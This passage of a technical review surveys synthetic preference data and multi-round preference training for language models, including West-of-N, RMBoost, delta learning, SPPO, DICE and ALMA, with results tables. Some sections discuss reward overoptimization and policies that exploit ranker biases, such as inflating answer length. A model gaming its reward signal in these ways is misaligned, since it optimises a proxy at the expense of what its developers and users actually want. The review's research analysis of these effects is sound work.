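**On-policy sampling.** The West-of-N responses were orders of magnitude more probable under the policy than those in the human data. Removing the least probable pairs raised accuracy less than confidence filtering did, but it made the reward model better at picking among the policy's own responses. This is indirect evidence that reward models benefit from training on responses the policy is likely to generate. A direct test would compare on-policy and off-policy pairs with equally accurate labels.

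Across six sets of base preferences, having the base ranker label more pairs helped less when the ranker was less accurate. This was the case on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the ranker agreed with people on only 66.9% of pairs.

### AI feedback and contrasting prompts

Pace and colleagues compared West-of-N with two other sources of synthetic pairs. The first was AI feedback, in which Google's PaLM 2 Bison model labelled existing pairs of responses from the human datasets. The second, reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), needs no judge. It gives a model two opposite prompts, such as requests for a coherent summary and an incoherent one, and treats the response to the first as better.

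Pace and colleagues mixed the synthetic pairs from each method with the same human data, and West-of-N gave larger gains than AI feedback or RLCD. But only West-of-N used responses from the policy itself. The AI feedback judge labelled older responses, and RLCD's responses came from another model with unusual prompts. Part of West-of-N's advantage may therefore come from the responses it used. AI feedback looked especially strong when GPT-4 judged the results, which Pace and colleagues recognise as a possible bias.

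The methods can also be combined in a fully synthetic pipeline. Using West-of-N to extend base preferences from AI feedback gave results similar to starting from human preferences.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between these methods. AI feedback can use ordinary responses but makes labelling errors, while RLCD avoids many of those errors but produces responses unlike those the reward model will later score. The paper's analysis weights each labelled pair by its probability in the synthetic data divided by its probability in clean human data. If every weight is 1, training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on human ones.

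Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.95, and the AI judge flips 20% of labels. The label "A is better" appears with probability 0.95 · 0.8 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.77, so its weight is 0.77/0.95, or 0.81. The label "B is better" appears with probability 0.23, so its weight is 0.23/0.05, or 4.6. Labelling errors therefore distort the training data far more on clear pairs than on close ones.

In RMBoost, a model writes one response normally, and the program selects whether the second should be better or worse. The model then writes the second by editing the first on listed qualities such as relevance or accuracy. To make a news summary worse, for example, it might leave out the main event. Shen and colleagues tested this on three datasets with four base models for the reward model. RMBoost gave more accurate reward models than the other synthetic methods, and policies trained with them won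 more comparisons. The deliberate errors may still differ from those a policy makes by itself.

### Small models as annotators

A developer with human labels for some pairs can also train a small model to label the rest. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, on part of HH-RLHF and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger models on these labels with DPO. They trained control models on the human labels for the same pairs.

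Tao and Li scored the trained models' answers with a separate large reward model, whose output they call the gold reward. Policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters scored about the same or higher when trained on the small model's labels than when trained on human labels. When GPT-4 compared five pairs of policies on 100 prompts, the win rates were close to 50%, although a sample that small has a standard error of about five percentage points. Labels from OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B gave similar results to those from OPT-125M, and the small trained annotator sometimes did better than GPT-4 given only a prompt.

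The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To see how much the disagreements mattered, Tao and Li trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on different subsets:

| Pairs used, all with the small model's labels | Gold reward | Gain over the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only pairs where people agreed | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Only pairs where people disagreed | 4.01 | 1.79 |

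Removing every pair where the small model disagreed with the human label didn't help. A policy trained only on the small model's labels for those pairs still kept more than two thirds of the gain. Tao and Li's explanation is that the human labels were often wrong. In 44.3% of these pairs, the small model's choice had the higher gold reward.

That can only be part of the explanation, because the chosen responses in those pairs scored slightly lower on average than the rejected ones (5.17 against 5.53). Before DPO, however, Tao and Li fine-tuned the policy to imitate the chosen responses. This would teach an untuned model to answer as an assistant, whichever response the annotator picked. Much of the measured gain probably came from this step, which makes the experiment insensitive to label quality.

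Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, made more use of the annotator's confidence. They trained OPT-125M to label data for OPT-1.3B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B to label data for a 7B Qwen model. On HH-RLHF, training on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps gave better results than training on all the pairs, whether the labels came from a small model or from people.

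Their main method keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a weight:

weight = 2 · (sigmoid(m) − 0.5)

Here m is the difference between the annotator's scores for the two responses. A pair with a difference of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10, and one with a difference of 2 gets 0.76. Weighting reduces a pair's influence gradually as the difference shrinks, whereas a filter has a sharp cut-off. The weighted method with human labels for 20% of the data outperformed ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it.

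The models trained on human labels used all the pairs, so we can't tell whether the small model's labels were better or clear-cut pairs were more useful. A fairer control would use human labels on the same selected 30%. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and used a reward model for scoring.

### Two weak responses can teach a stronger model

The experiments with small annotators suggest that a small model's labels can be good enough. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether weak responses can be good enough too. They applied delta learning, the principle behind Olmo 3's preference pairs, to responses that the model in training could already match or beat.

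The first experiment used bold section headings, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and continued far beyond the examples. A consistent bias in a ranker, such as a slight preference for headings, could have the same effect.

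The next experiment tested general quality instead of headings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. DPO on pairs that ranked its own responses above those of the smaller 3B model raised the average to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small, but the drop with reversed pairs shows that the order of the labels mattered.

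The largest test used the prompts from Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues started from the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and replaced the synthetic pairs with pairs of responses from two small models. They always marked the response from the larger of the two as chosen, without using a judge.

| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
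| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, yet its pairs raised the policy's average by 6.2 points. Their 0.4-point lead over the original pairs is too small to mean much, but matching the original pairs is impressive. Data from the same two Qwen models also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, with an average of 55.0 against 54.8. Labelling the Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, and generating the small models' responses took about 6% as much computation.

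Model size was a crude label, but it agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o brought no overall benefit, with an average score of 62.9, but it raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4. This suggests that an average can hide an effect on truthfulness.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between this direction and the correct one. Let α₀ be the cosine of that angle for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. Training moves the student in the direction of the better teacher minus the worse. With a suitable step size and amount of training, the student improves if

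(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. Unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so the overlap is usually smaller than 0.10. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

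Language models may not meet the condition that the errors be unrelated, because two models trained on similar text can share systematic errors with each other and with the student. Errors common to both teachers cancel in the difference, but training can reinforce an error that the better teacher shares with the student.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues tested the limits of the method by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

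Two datasets made the policy worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, while the rejected ones came from the 32B model in one dataset and the 14B model in the other. The probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, so the policy may have been learning to avoid answers better than its own. The chosen responses were still better than the rejected ones, but the rejected ones contained too much that was worth keeping.

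Better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, after which further improvement added little. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the policy, helped less than the gap alone would predict.

By contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that better chosen responses consistently improved performance, while the quality of the rejected ones had a limited effect. Xiao and colleagues also found that, with the rejected response fixed at two standard deviations below the mean, win rates rose as the chosen response moved up. However, this also widened the gap between the two responses.

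The starting model may explain part of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues point out that the Tülu model had already learned to imitate strong responses before DPO. A less trained model could still learn from the content of a good chosen response as well as from its contrast with the rejected one.

### What filtering adds and removes

Later experiments generally support filtering, but they differ on what to keep. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), simulated users of varying attentiveness chose between responses. Keeping only data from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the reward after DPO by more than 10% and the win rate by about 5%. This is a favourable case for filtering because the simulation included careless users by design.

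*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tests the filters used to build UltraMix, a mixture of existing preference datasets. One filter removes pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response below the rejected one. The others select for quality and for a suitable range of tasks. Using all the filters together worked best. Leaving out the reward-model filter hurt results, but using it alone generally gave worse results than using only the quality filter.

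A small subset can also outperform the whole dataset. In *DEFT*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared word frequencies in the chosen and rejected responses of HH-RLHF to find words typical of each. They kept the 5% of examples on which the model's predictions least matched this difference in word frequencies. Using this subset instead of the whole dataset raised Llama-3-8B's average reward after DPO from 57.72 to 61.60, and from 70.61 to 72.67 on a version of the dataset with added ChatGPT responses.

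On that second version, however, the harmlessness reward fell from 74.23 to 71.45, while the helpfulness reward rose from 69.27 to 73.12. A filter can therefore raise the average reward while lowering the reward for one of the data's aims. Zhu and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that favoured words typical of chosen responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of the filter.

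The clearest evidence that filtering can be harmful still comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which filtering worsened reward models trained on human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the loss of data. A developer can replace discarded synthetic pairs by sampling more, but replacing human-labeled pairs costs money.

It is unclear whether a filter should keep easy or hard pairs. Confidence filters keep pairs that are easy to tell apart. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping hard pairs, defined as those with a small margin in the DPO loss, and reports better results than selecting pairs with large margins. The better choice may depend on how reliable the labels are. A hard pair with a reliable label can correct a mistake the policy still makes, but a weak ranker is most likely to mislabel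 hard pairs.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's usefulness depends on the model and the training settings. This fits Geng and colleagues' result, in which pairs from the 72B model harmed an 8B policy, though they might have helped a stronger one. A filter tuned on one policy may therefore need retesting on another.

### When label accuracy matters most

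Accuracy and the size of the gap work together. Suppose two responses differ in quality by g on average, a share a of the labels is right, and errors are equally likely on close and clear pairs. The average advantage of the chosen response is then

(2a − 1) · g

A gap of 1.0 with 80% accuracy gives an advantage of 0.6, while a gap of 0.4 with 95% accuracy gives only 0.36. On Geng and colleagues' scale, the first dataset would be past the 0.55 threshold where gains levelled off, despite its worse labels. Relabelling with GPT-4o didn't raise the average score, perhaps also because the advantage was already large enough. The threshold comes from one starting model and one judge, so it is only a rough guide.

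Errors usually do less damage than expected from the formula, because they tend to occur on pairs of similar quality. Tao and Li's small model disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. If those disagreements had been spread evenly, its chosen responses would have had about a fifth of the advantage of the human-chosen ones. They had about four fifths of it when measured by gold reward (1.23 against 1.52).

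Accuracy matters more when the two responses in a pair are nearly equal in quality, which is often the case when one policy writes only two. Plain self-training failed under these conditions, while West-of-N succeeded by choosing responses further apart in quality. Systematic errors are dangerous whatever the size of that gap. In the experiment with headings, a difference of one heading per pair was enough to ruin the style of the model's answers.

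A judge needs different skills for tasks with right answers than for matters of taste. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter judges to reason before choosing a response. Training them to consider many qualities raised accuracy on subjective preferences from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on questions of correctness from 72.2% to 70.2%. Training them to solve the problem first raised accuracy on correctness to 72.8% but lowered it on preferences to 65.9%. Training on a mixture of the two raised accuracy to 70.0% on preferences and 73.5% on correctness. After further training with reinforcement learning, the mixed judge also gave the best results when used to label pairs for DPO. For a mathematics prompt, a developer may gain more from a judge that can solve the problem than from a pair of responses that differ more in style.

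The source of the responses matters most when their quality is far from the policy's. The Tülu model improved less when trained on pairs from much weaker models, and training on pairs of two strong responses could make it worse. But the responses don't need to be on-policy, since the small Qwen models wrote both responses in the most successful pairs. On-policy responses have a clearer advantage for training a reward model, because it will later score the policy's own responses.

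There is less evidence on prompt variety because most of these experiments kept the prompts fixed. In the Tülu 3 experiments, which varied them, new prompts helped, while recombining old responses or changing the judge made little difference. If the gap is already wide and the labels have no strong bias, new prompts are therefore probably a better use of money than a more accurate judge.

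## Experiments that repeat the loop

After one round of training, the policy writes different responses, so a developer can sample, rank and train again. Studies differ in what they change between rounds. Some collect new responses but keep the same ranker throughout. In others, the ranker also changes, either because developers retrain it or because the policy ranks its own responses. A few also generate new prompts. Each round can amplify the faults of a fixed ranker, and a ranker that learns from the loop can acquire new faults.

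### Three losses with one ranker

The most direct comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds each with DPO, SPPO or identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier alternative to DPO. They followed Snorkel AI's procedure, with the same prompts and with PairRM as the ranker.

Let a be β times the log-ratio of the chosen response, and b the same quantity for the rejected one. For a pair with a certain winner, the losses are

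DPO: −log sigmoid(a − b)

IPO: (a − b − 1)²

SPPO: (a − 0.5)² + (b + 0.5)²

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap between a and b, while SPPO gives each response its own target. Suppose training moves a to −2 and b to −3, making both responses less probable. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 and the IPO loss falls from 1 to 0, but the SPPO loss rises from 0.5 to 12.5. SPPO therefore discourages the fall in the chosen response's probability that DPO permits. This could matter more over several rounds, since each round starts from the previous round's policy.

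| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | Average of six academic tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 65.74 | 41.93 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 | 65.62 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 | 65.38 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 | 64.52 | 32.30 |
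| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 | 66.52 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 | 64.66 | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | 64.72 | 37.45 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 | 66.67 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 | 66.75 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 | 66.40 | 42.68 |

In head-to-head comparisons, PairRM ranked each newer model above the older ones, regardless of training method. It also ranked IPO's final model above SPPO's, although IPO's had the lower win rate on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long answers, since IPO's answers were the longest.

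Some of the changes between rounds are too small to interpret, because the difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about two points. DPO's three length-controlled scores are practically equal, and its apparent peak in round two may be chance. IPO's decline and SPPO's rise, each of about 3.7 points, are more likely to be real.

The fall in DPO's academic average comes entirely from mathematics. Between rounds one and three, its GSM8K score dropped by eight points, while the average of the other five tests rose slightly. PairRM's near-chance accuracy on reasoning pairs is a plausible cause.

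The starting model also affected the outcome. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and SPPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and 38.77% over three rounds. The academic average also rose every round, from 68.37 to 70.29, and TruthfulQA contributed the most to that increase. GSM8K fell from 75.89 to 74.91, which could easily be noise.

SPPO also differs from DPO in that it estimates a response's win rate against all five samples instead of using only a win or loss. Wu and colleagues tested whether this extra information mattered by estimating the win rate from the chosen and rejected responses alone. After three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate was 28.26%, almost the same as with all five samples. Its raw win rate was 28.22% instead of 31.02%, and its answers were about 200 characters shorter. The additional comparisons may therefore have mainly made the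 answers longer.

The separate targets are therefore the likelier source of SPPO's advantage, but that advantage is uncertain because Snorkel AI's own model, trained with ordinary DPO, had reached 26.39%, about two points below SPPO's final score.

### Length growth under a larger reward model

A stronger ranker doesn't prevent answers from growing longer. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a pointwise reward model with 34 billion parameters to train OpenChat-3.5, an open model with seven billion. The first round used responses from the Nectar dataset, which GPT-4 had already ranked. In the next two rounds, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt and the reward model chose between them.

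With ordinary DPO, answers grew to about 5,600 characters by the third round, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and four times as long as the starting model's. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, one model produced a long numbered list that included lunar eclipses and equinoxes, and stated that a full moon is almost as bright as the sun. Liu and colleagues describe such answers as full of meaningless repetition.

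AlpacaEval penalised the model's long answers less than one might expect. The model won 57.6% of comparisons before the length correction and 45.5% after it, while the starting model won 17.7% after correction. The paper's text gives the corrected figure as 12%, but its results table gives 45.5%, which is about 12 points below the uncorrected rate. A developer who tracked only the corrected score would have seen a large improvement, even though the model's answers had become unreasonably long.

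Their remedy adds a term for length to the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · margin + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

The margin is the usual difference in log-ratios, and length is in tokens. α is 0.02, and the length term applies from the second round. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the term adds 2 inside the sigmoid, which lowers the loss, so the pair has little effect on training. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 2 and the pair has a larger effect. When the margin is zero, the second pair gets e² (about 7.4) times as much weight as the first.

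With the penalty, the length-controlled win rate rose to 29.4%, 42.1% and 50.5% over the three rounds, while answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. The MT-Bench score, judged here by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 6.59 to 7.02 with the penalty but fell to 6.41 after three rounds without it.

Results on other tests were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, DPO on the first round's pairs alone scored 22.1, compared with 20.7 for three rounds with the length penalty and 18.1 for three rounds without it. The GSM8K score rose from 72.02 to 73.69 in the first round, then fell to 66.41 in the second and 65.81 in the third. As in the experiment with PairRM, mathematics accounts for all of the decline in the academic average after round one. The length penalty couldn't prevent this, because answers can contain more mistakes without getting longer.

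The experiment also shows why developers sample new responses after the first round. Training on fresh responses brought a significant gain, but further passes over the first round's pairs did not. The responses' average reward model score rose across the three successive datasets, from −6.57 to −5.28 to −4.31.

### Overconfidence about similar responses

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of instability in SPPO and pointed to the extreme probabilities that PairRM gives to near-identical responses. The size of SPPO's targets explains why this could do harm. In the full method, training moves a response's log-ratio towards

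η · (average win rate − 0.5)

with η = 1,000. A response that is almost certain to beat the other four has an average win rate of about 0.9, because its comparison with itself counts as half a win. Its target is therefore 400. No ordinary response can reach that. If a 400-token response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, its total is −200, so its log-ratio can rise by at most 200. In practice, the target determines how hard training pushes until it stops. If two responses differ by only a few words and PairRM is sure that one is better, training tries to drive them far apart on the basis of a difference that may mean nothing.

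S-SPPO applies the similarity correction described earlier, which lowers the target from 400 to 40 when the similarity is 0.9. An encoder with 23 million parameters measures the similarity. A second term in the loss penalises the policy when its internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses point in similar directions. This is meant to keep the policy able to tell responses apart once many targets are close to zero.

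The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Round | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: SPPO | S-SPPO | Arena-Hard: SPPO | S-SPPO | MT-Bench: SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.73% | 31.33% | 31.0 | 30.0 | 8.01 | 8.03 |
| 2 | 35.15% | 37.07% | 30.1 | 30.6 | 7.97 | 8.21 |
| 3 | 38.77% | 40.95% | 29.8 | 31.5 | 7.93 | 8.22 |

SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell by 1.2 points, which Chen and colleagues describe as a severe collapse. However, the test has 500 questions, and a single score near 30 has a standard error of about two points. SPPO's score on MT-Bench fell by 0.08 on a ten-point scale. Both scores fell steadily, which is some evidence of a decline, but the same model gained seven points on AlpacaEval over those rounds.

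S-SPPO also ended ahead on Mistral, with a length-controlled win rate of 30.84%, and its answers were somewhat longer than SPPO's on both models. To measure the effect of each of its two parts, Chen and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 evaluation with a newer version of the AlpacaEval judge. SPPO scored 44.79% after three rounds. Reducing the ranker's confidence alone raised this to 46.16%, separating the internal vectors alone raised it to 45.20%, and doing both raised it to 47.46%.

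These gains fit the proposed explanation but don't establish it. S-SPPO weakens the targets for most pairs, since two responses to the same prompt are usually quite similar. A run with a smaller η for every pair would show whether the gains depend on similarity or whether SPPO's targets were too strong overall.

After three rounds of SPPO on Llama-3, Wu and colleagues measured a one-point fall on the GSM8K mathematics test, while Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 76.4% to 78.2%. Differences in how the teams ran the test were evidently enough to turn a fall into a rise, so changes this small are weak evidence that the training helped or hurt.

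### Judges that change with the policy

A developer can also update the judge so that it might keep up with the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes the best-known example, in which Llama 2 70B scored its own responses against written criteria and learned from the resulting pairs through DPO. Wu and colleagues list its raw AlpacaEval win rates as 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% for three successive versions. The first version had only supervised fine-tuning, so two rounds of DPO produced the gain. The average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters across these versions, and without length-controlled scores we can't tell how much of the improvement came from longer answers.

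DPO training produces another judge without further training. The formula behind DPO implies that β times a response's log-ratio acts as a reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this reward in a method called DICE, described in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They ranked 16 new responses per prompt, trained on the best and worst, and repeated the process. From the second round on, the judge compares the latest policy with the one before it, so a response scores highly if the previous round made it more probable. Each round therefore extends the changes made in the last one, including any mistakes.

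Length was again the first problem. In the first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers subtracted a penalty of α per character from the reward and searched for the α that made the average difference as small as possible. With α = 0.023, the difference fell to −21 characters.

For Zephyr, one of the two starting models, most of the improvement came from this length penalty. One round without it raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.69% to only 13.32%, while one round with it raised the rate to 18.88%. Doubling the penalty shortened answers to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.40%.

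DICE also replaces half of the new pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, which the starting models had already trained on. Mistakes in judging the new pairs can then affect only half of the dataset. With the length penalty in place, adding the UltraFeedback pairs raised the first-round score only from 18.88% to 19.03%, but an equal mixture gave the best results over two rounds. GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback responses, so the method needs no new outside feedback but still depends on GPT-4's earlier ratings.

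| Method | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3 8B, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 19.03% | 20.71% | 25.08% | 27.55% |
| The policy, prompted to score its own responses | 15.36% | 14.14% | 20.30% | 21.80% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.40% | 4.96% | 20.22% | 21.04% |

These are length-controlled win rates, and the Llama-3 model started at 18.20%. DICE gained in both rounds, but much less in the second. Chen, Liu and colleagues report no further improvement after three rounds.

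The prompted judge may have done worse because it gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5. With 16 responses and six possible scores, some responses must tie, often including the best ones. Continued training on the original pairs ruined the Zephyr model in the second round, which again shows the danger of repeating rounds without new responses.

DICE may succeed partly because its implicit reward is judging familiar material. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained from the same starting point on the same preferences.

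Pace and colleagues found that training a reward model on the policy's own responses can matter more than its accuracy on old test data. They repeated West-of-N after reinforcement learning had changed the policy. In each round, the latest reward model labelled new responses for training the next one. Accuracy gains on held-out human preferences shrank with repetition, but the reward model became better at picking the best of the policy's responses. The human preference pairs compared responses from older models, so accuracy on them was a poor measure of how well the reward model judged the current policy's responses.

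A fall in accuracy outside the training data can also indicate real damage. Mahan and colleagues repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama judge to write out its reasoning before choosing a response. They kept only reasoning that led to the choice recorded in UltraFeedback. The judge learned from one of three sources of reasoning in the first round, and from its own reasoning after that.

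| Source of the first round's reasoning | Accuracy on UltraFeedback, rounds 1 to 3 | Accuracy on RewardBench, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The 8B judge itself | 68.63%, 67.68%, 67.38% | 77.34%, 77.61%, 77.05% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.50%, 70.13%, 69.58% | 77.09%, 68.78%, 63.43% |
| GPT-4 | 62.85%, 68.55%, 71.73% | 69.58%, 75.63%, 78.29% |

The judge that started from Llama 70B's reasoning lost less than one point on UltraFeedback but almost 14 on RewardBench, so a developer who tested it only on UltraFeedback would have missed the problem. The recorded choices were the same throughout, so worse labels can't explain the drop. Mahan and colleagues suggest that a judge learns poorly from reasoning unlike its own and recovers when it trains on its own reasoning. That fits the judge that started from GPT-4's reasoning, but the one that started from Llama 70B's got worse once it began training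 on its own.

### Runs of four, five and ten rounds

Some loops have run for longer. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) introduced SynPO, in which the model generates new prompts as well as responses, and reported better instruction-following after four rounds. Other long runs have also had a large supply of prompts.

In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran up to five rounds on mathematics and programming problems whose correct answers they didn't have. For each mathematics problem, the policy wrote many solutions, and the researchers treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions that reached that answer became chosen responses, and the others became rejected responses.

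Programs take more work to score because two correct programs can look quite different. A language model first writes test inputs. Jiao and colleagues then run all of the policy's programs on each input and treat the most common output as the expected one. A program's score is the share of tests it passes. Since some of the expected outputs will be wrong, the chosen program needs only to pass a minimum share of the tests and outscore the rejected one by a set margin.

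The best results came from starting with answers from GPT-4o and later switching to the policy's own majority votes. Mathstral-7B, an open mathematics model, improved from 58.3% to 68.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 85.6% to 90.3% on GSM8K. A seven-billion-parameter programming model improved from 21.1 to 24.6 on LiveCodeBench. Mathematics performance fell under PairRM and the 34-billion-parameter reward model, but these gains suggest that the labels, rather than repetition itself, caused those losses.

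This kind of loop uses up its problems. When the policy gives the same answer in every attempt, even a wrong one, there is no rejected solution to form a pair. Jiao and colleagues had about 1.6 million mathematics problems to draw on.

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) has the longest run and reports that its model kept improving for ten rounds. The starting model was the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no instruction training. The human-labelled data consisted of 5,000 example responses and 4,000 ratings for training a judge. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the final model averaged 8.22, compared with 8.25 for Meta's instruction-tuned version, which was trained on millions of human annotations.

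Their recipe differs from Snorkel AI's at almost every step:

1. The base model wrote 100 million prompts. The researchers sorted these into a million clusters, and each round used one unused prompt from each of 50,000 clusters, so that common requests didn't crowd out unusual ones.
2. Three models together wrote 200 responses to each prompt. Two were early versions that had only seen the human-written examples, and the third was the latest policy.
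3. A judge, which stayed the same in every round, selected the best response.
4. The base model was trained from scratch on the selected responses from all rounds so far, by imitation.

The judge rates responses from 0 to 10, and its score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.1, 9 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.3, the score is 9.2. This separates responses that would otherwise tie at 9, and it raised the judge's RewardBench accuracy by 17 points.

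Ten rounds of this procedure are not comparable to ten rounds of DPO. In every round, two thirds of the candidates come from models that the loop has not changed, and training does not start from the previous policy. By the tenth round, the newest responses make up about a ninth of the training data. Each round therefore changes the model less than the one before. Imitation also raises the probability of the chosen responses directly, which avoids the displacement that DPO allows. Yasunaga and colleagues combined all these measures, so it is unclear from their success which one allowed the loop to continue.

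### Why improvement stops

The oldest explanation is overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a large reward model play the part of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against these. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the true gain followed a simple curve:

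gain = d · (a − b · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b).

This curve shows how a loop could peak early, given the earlier result that three ideal rounds of best-of-5 equal one round of best-of-125. The largest possible divergences after one, two and three rounds are 0.81, 2.26 and 3.84 nats, so d is at most 0.90, 1.50 and 1.96. Suppose a is 1. If b is 0.33, the gains are about 0.63, 0.76 and 0.69, and the second round is the best. If a better ranker lowers b to 0.2, the gains are about 0.74, 1.05 and 1.19, and the third round still helps, so the number of useful rounds depends on the ranker. These values of b are invented, and real DPO training departs from ideal selection.

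With IPO, PairRM's ratings rose while the length-controlled win rate fell, as expected. For SPPO, Wu and colleagues offer evidence against overoptimization. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses raised the trained Mistral model's length-controlled win rate by 3.9 points after round one, 4.3 after round two and 3.6 after round three. PairRM could evidently still identify better responses after three rounds. But this test compares the policy's responses with one another, so it would not reveal a fault they all share.

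A ranker becomes less useful as responses become more similar, even if its errors stay the same size. In the earlier example, where quality and ranking errors vary equally, the best-ranked of five responses exceeds the worst-ranked by 1.64 in quality on average. If training halves the variation in quality, this difference falls to 0.52, and four fifths of the difference in score is now error. Sampling more responses and including some from earlier versions of the policy both help, which is one reason Yasunaga and colleagues used several versions.

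They also warn against reusing prompts, because once the policy has learned the selected response to a prompt, its new responses to that prompt vary less. But DICE drew on the same pool of about 10,000 prompts in both rounds, and the second round still brought gains of roughly two points.

### Is three rounds a limit?

| Method and starting model | Renewed each round | Rounds | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|
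| DPO with PairRM, Mistral 7B | Responses | 3 | Second for length-controlled win rate, none for academic average |
| IPO with PairRM, Mistral 7B | Responses | 3 | First for both |
| SPPO, Mistral 7B | Responses | 3 | Third for win rate, second for academic average |
| SPPO, Llama-3 8B | Responses | 3 | Third for both, first for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench |
| S-SPPO, Llama-3 8B | Responses | 3 | Third for win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench |
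| Length-regularized DPO, OpenChat 7B | Responses | 3 | Third for win rate, first for academic average |
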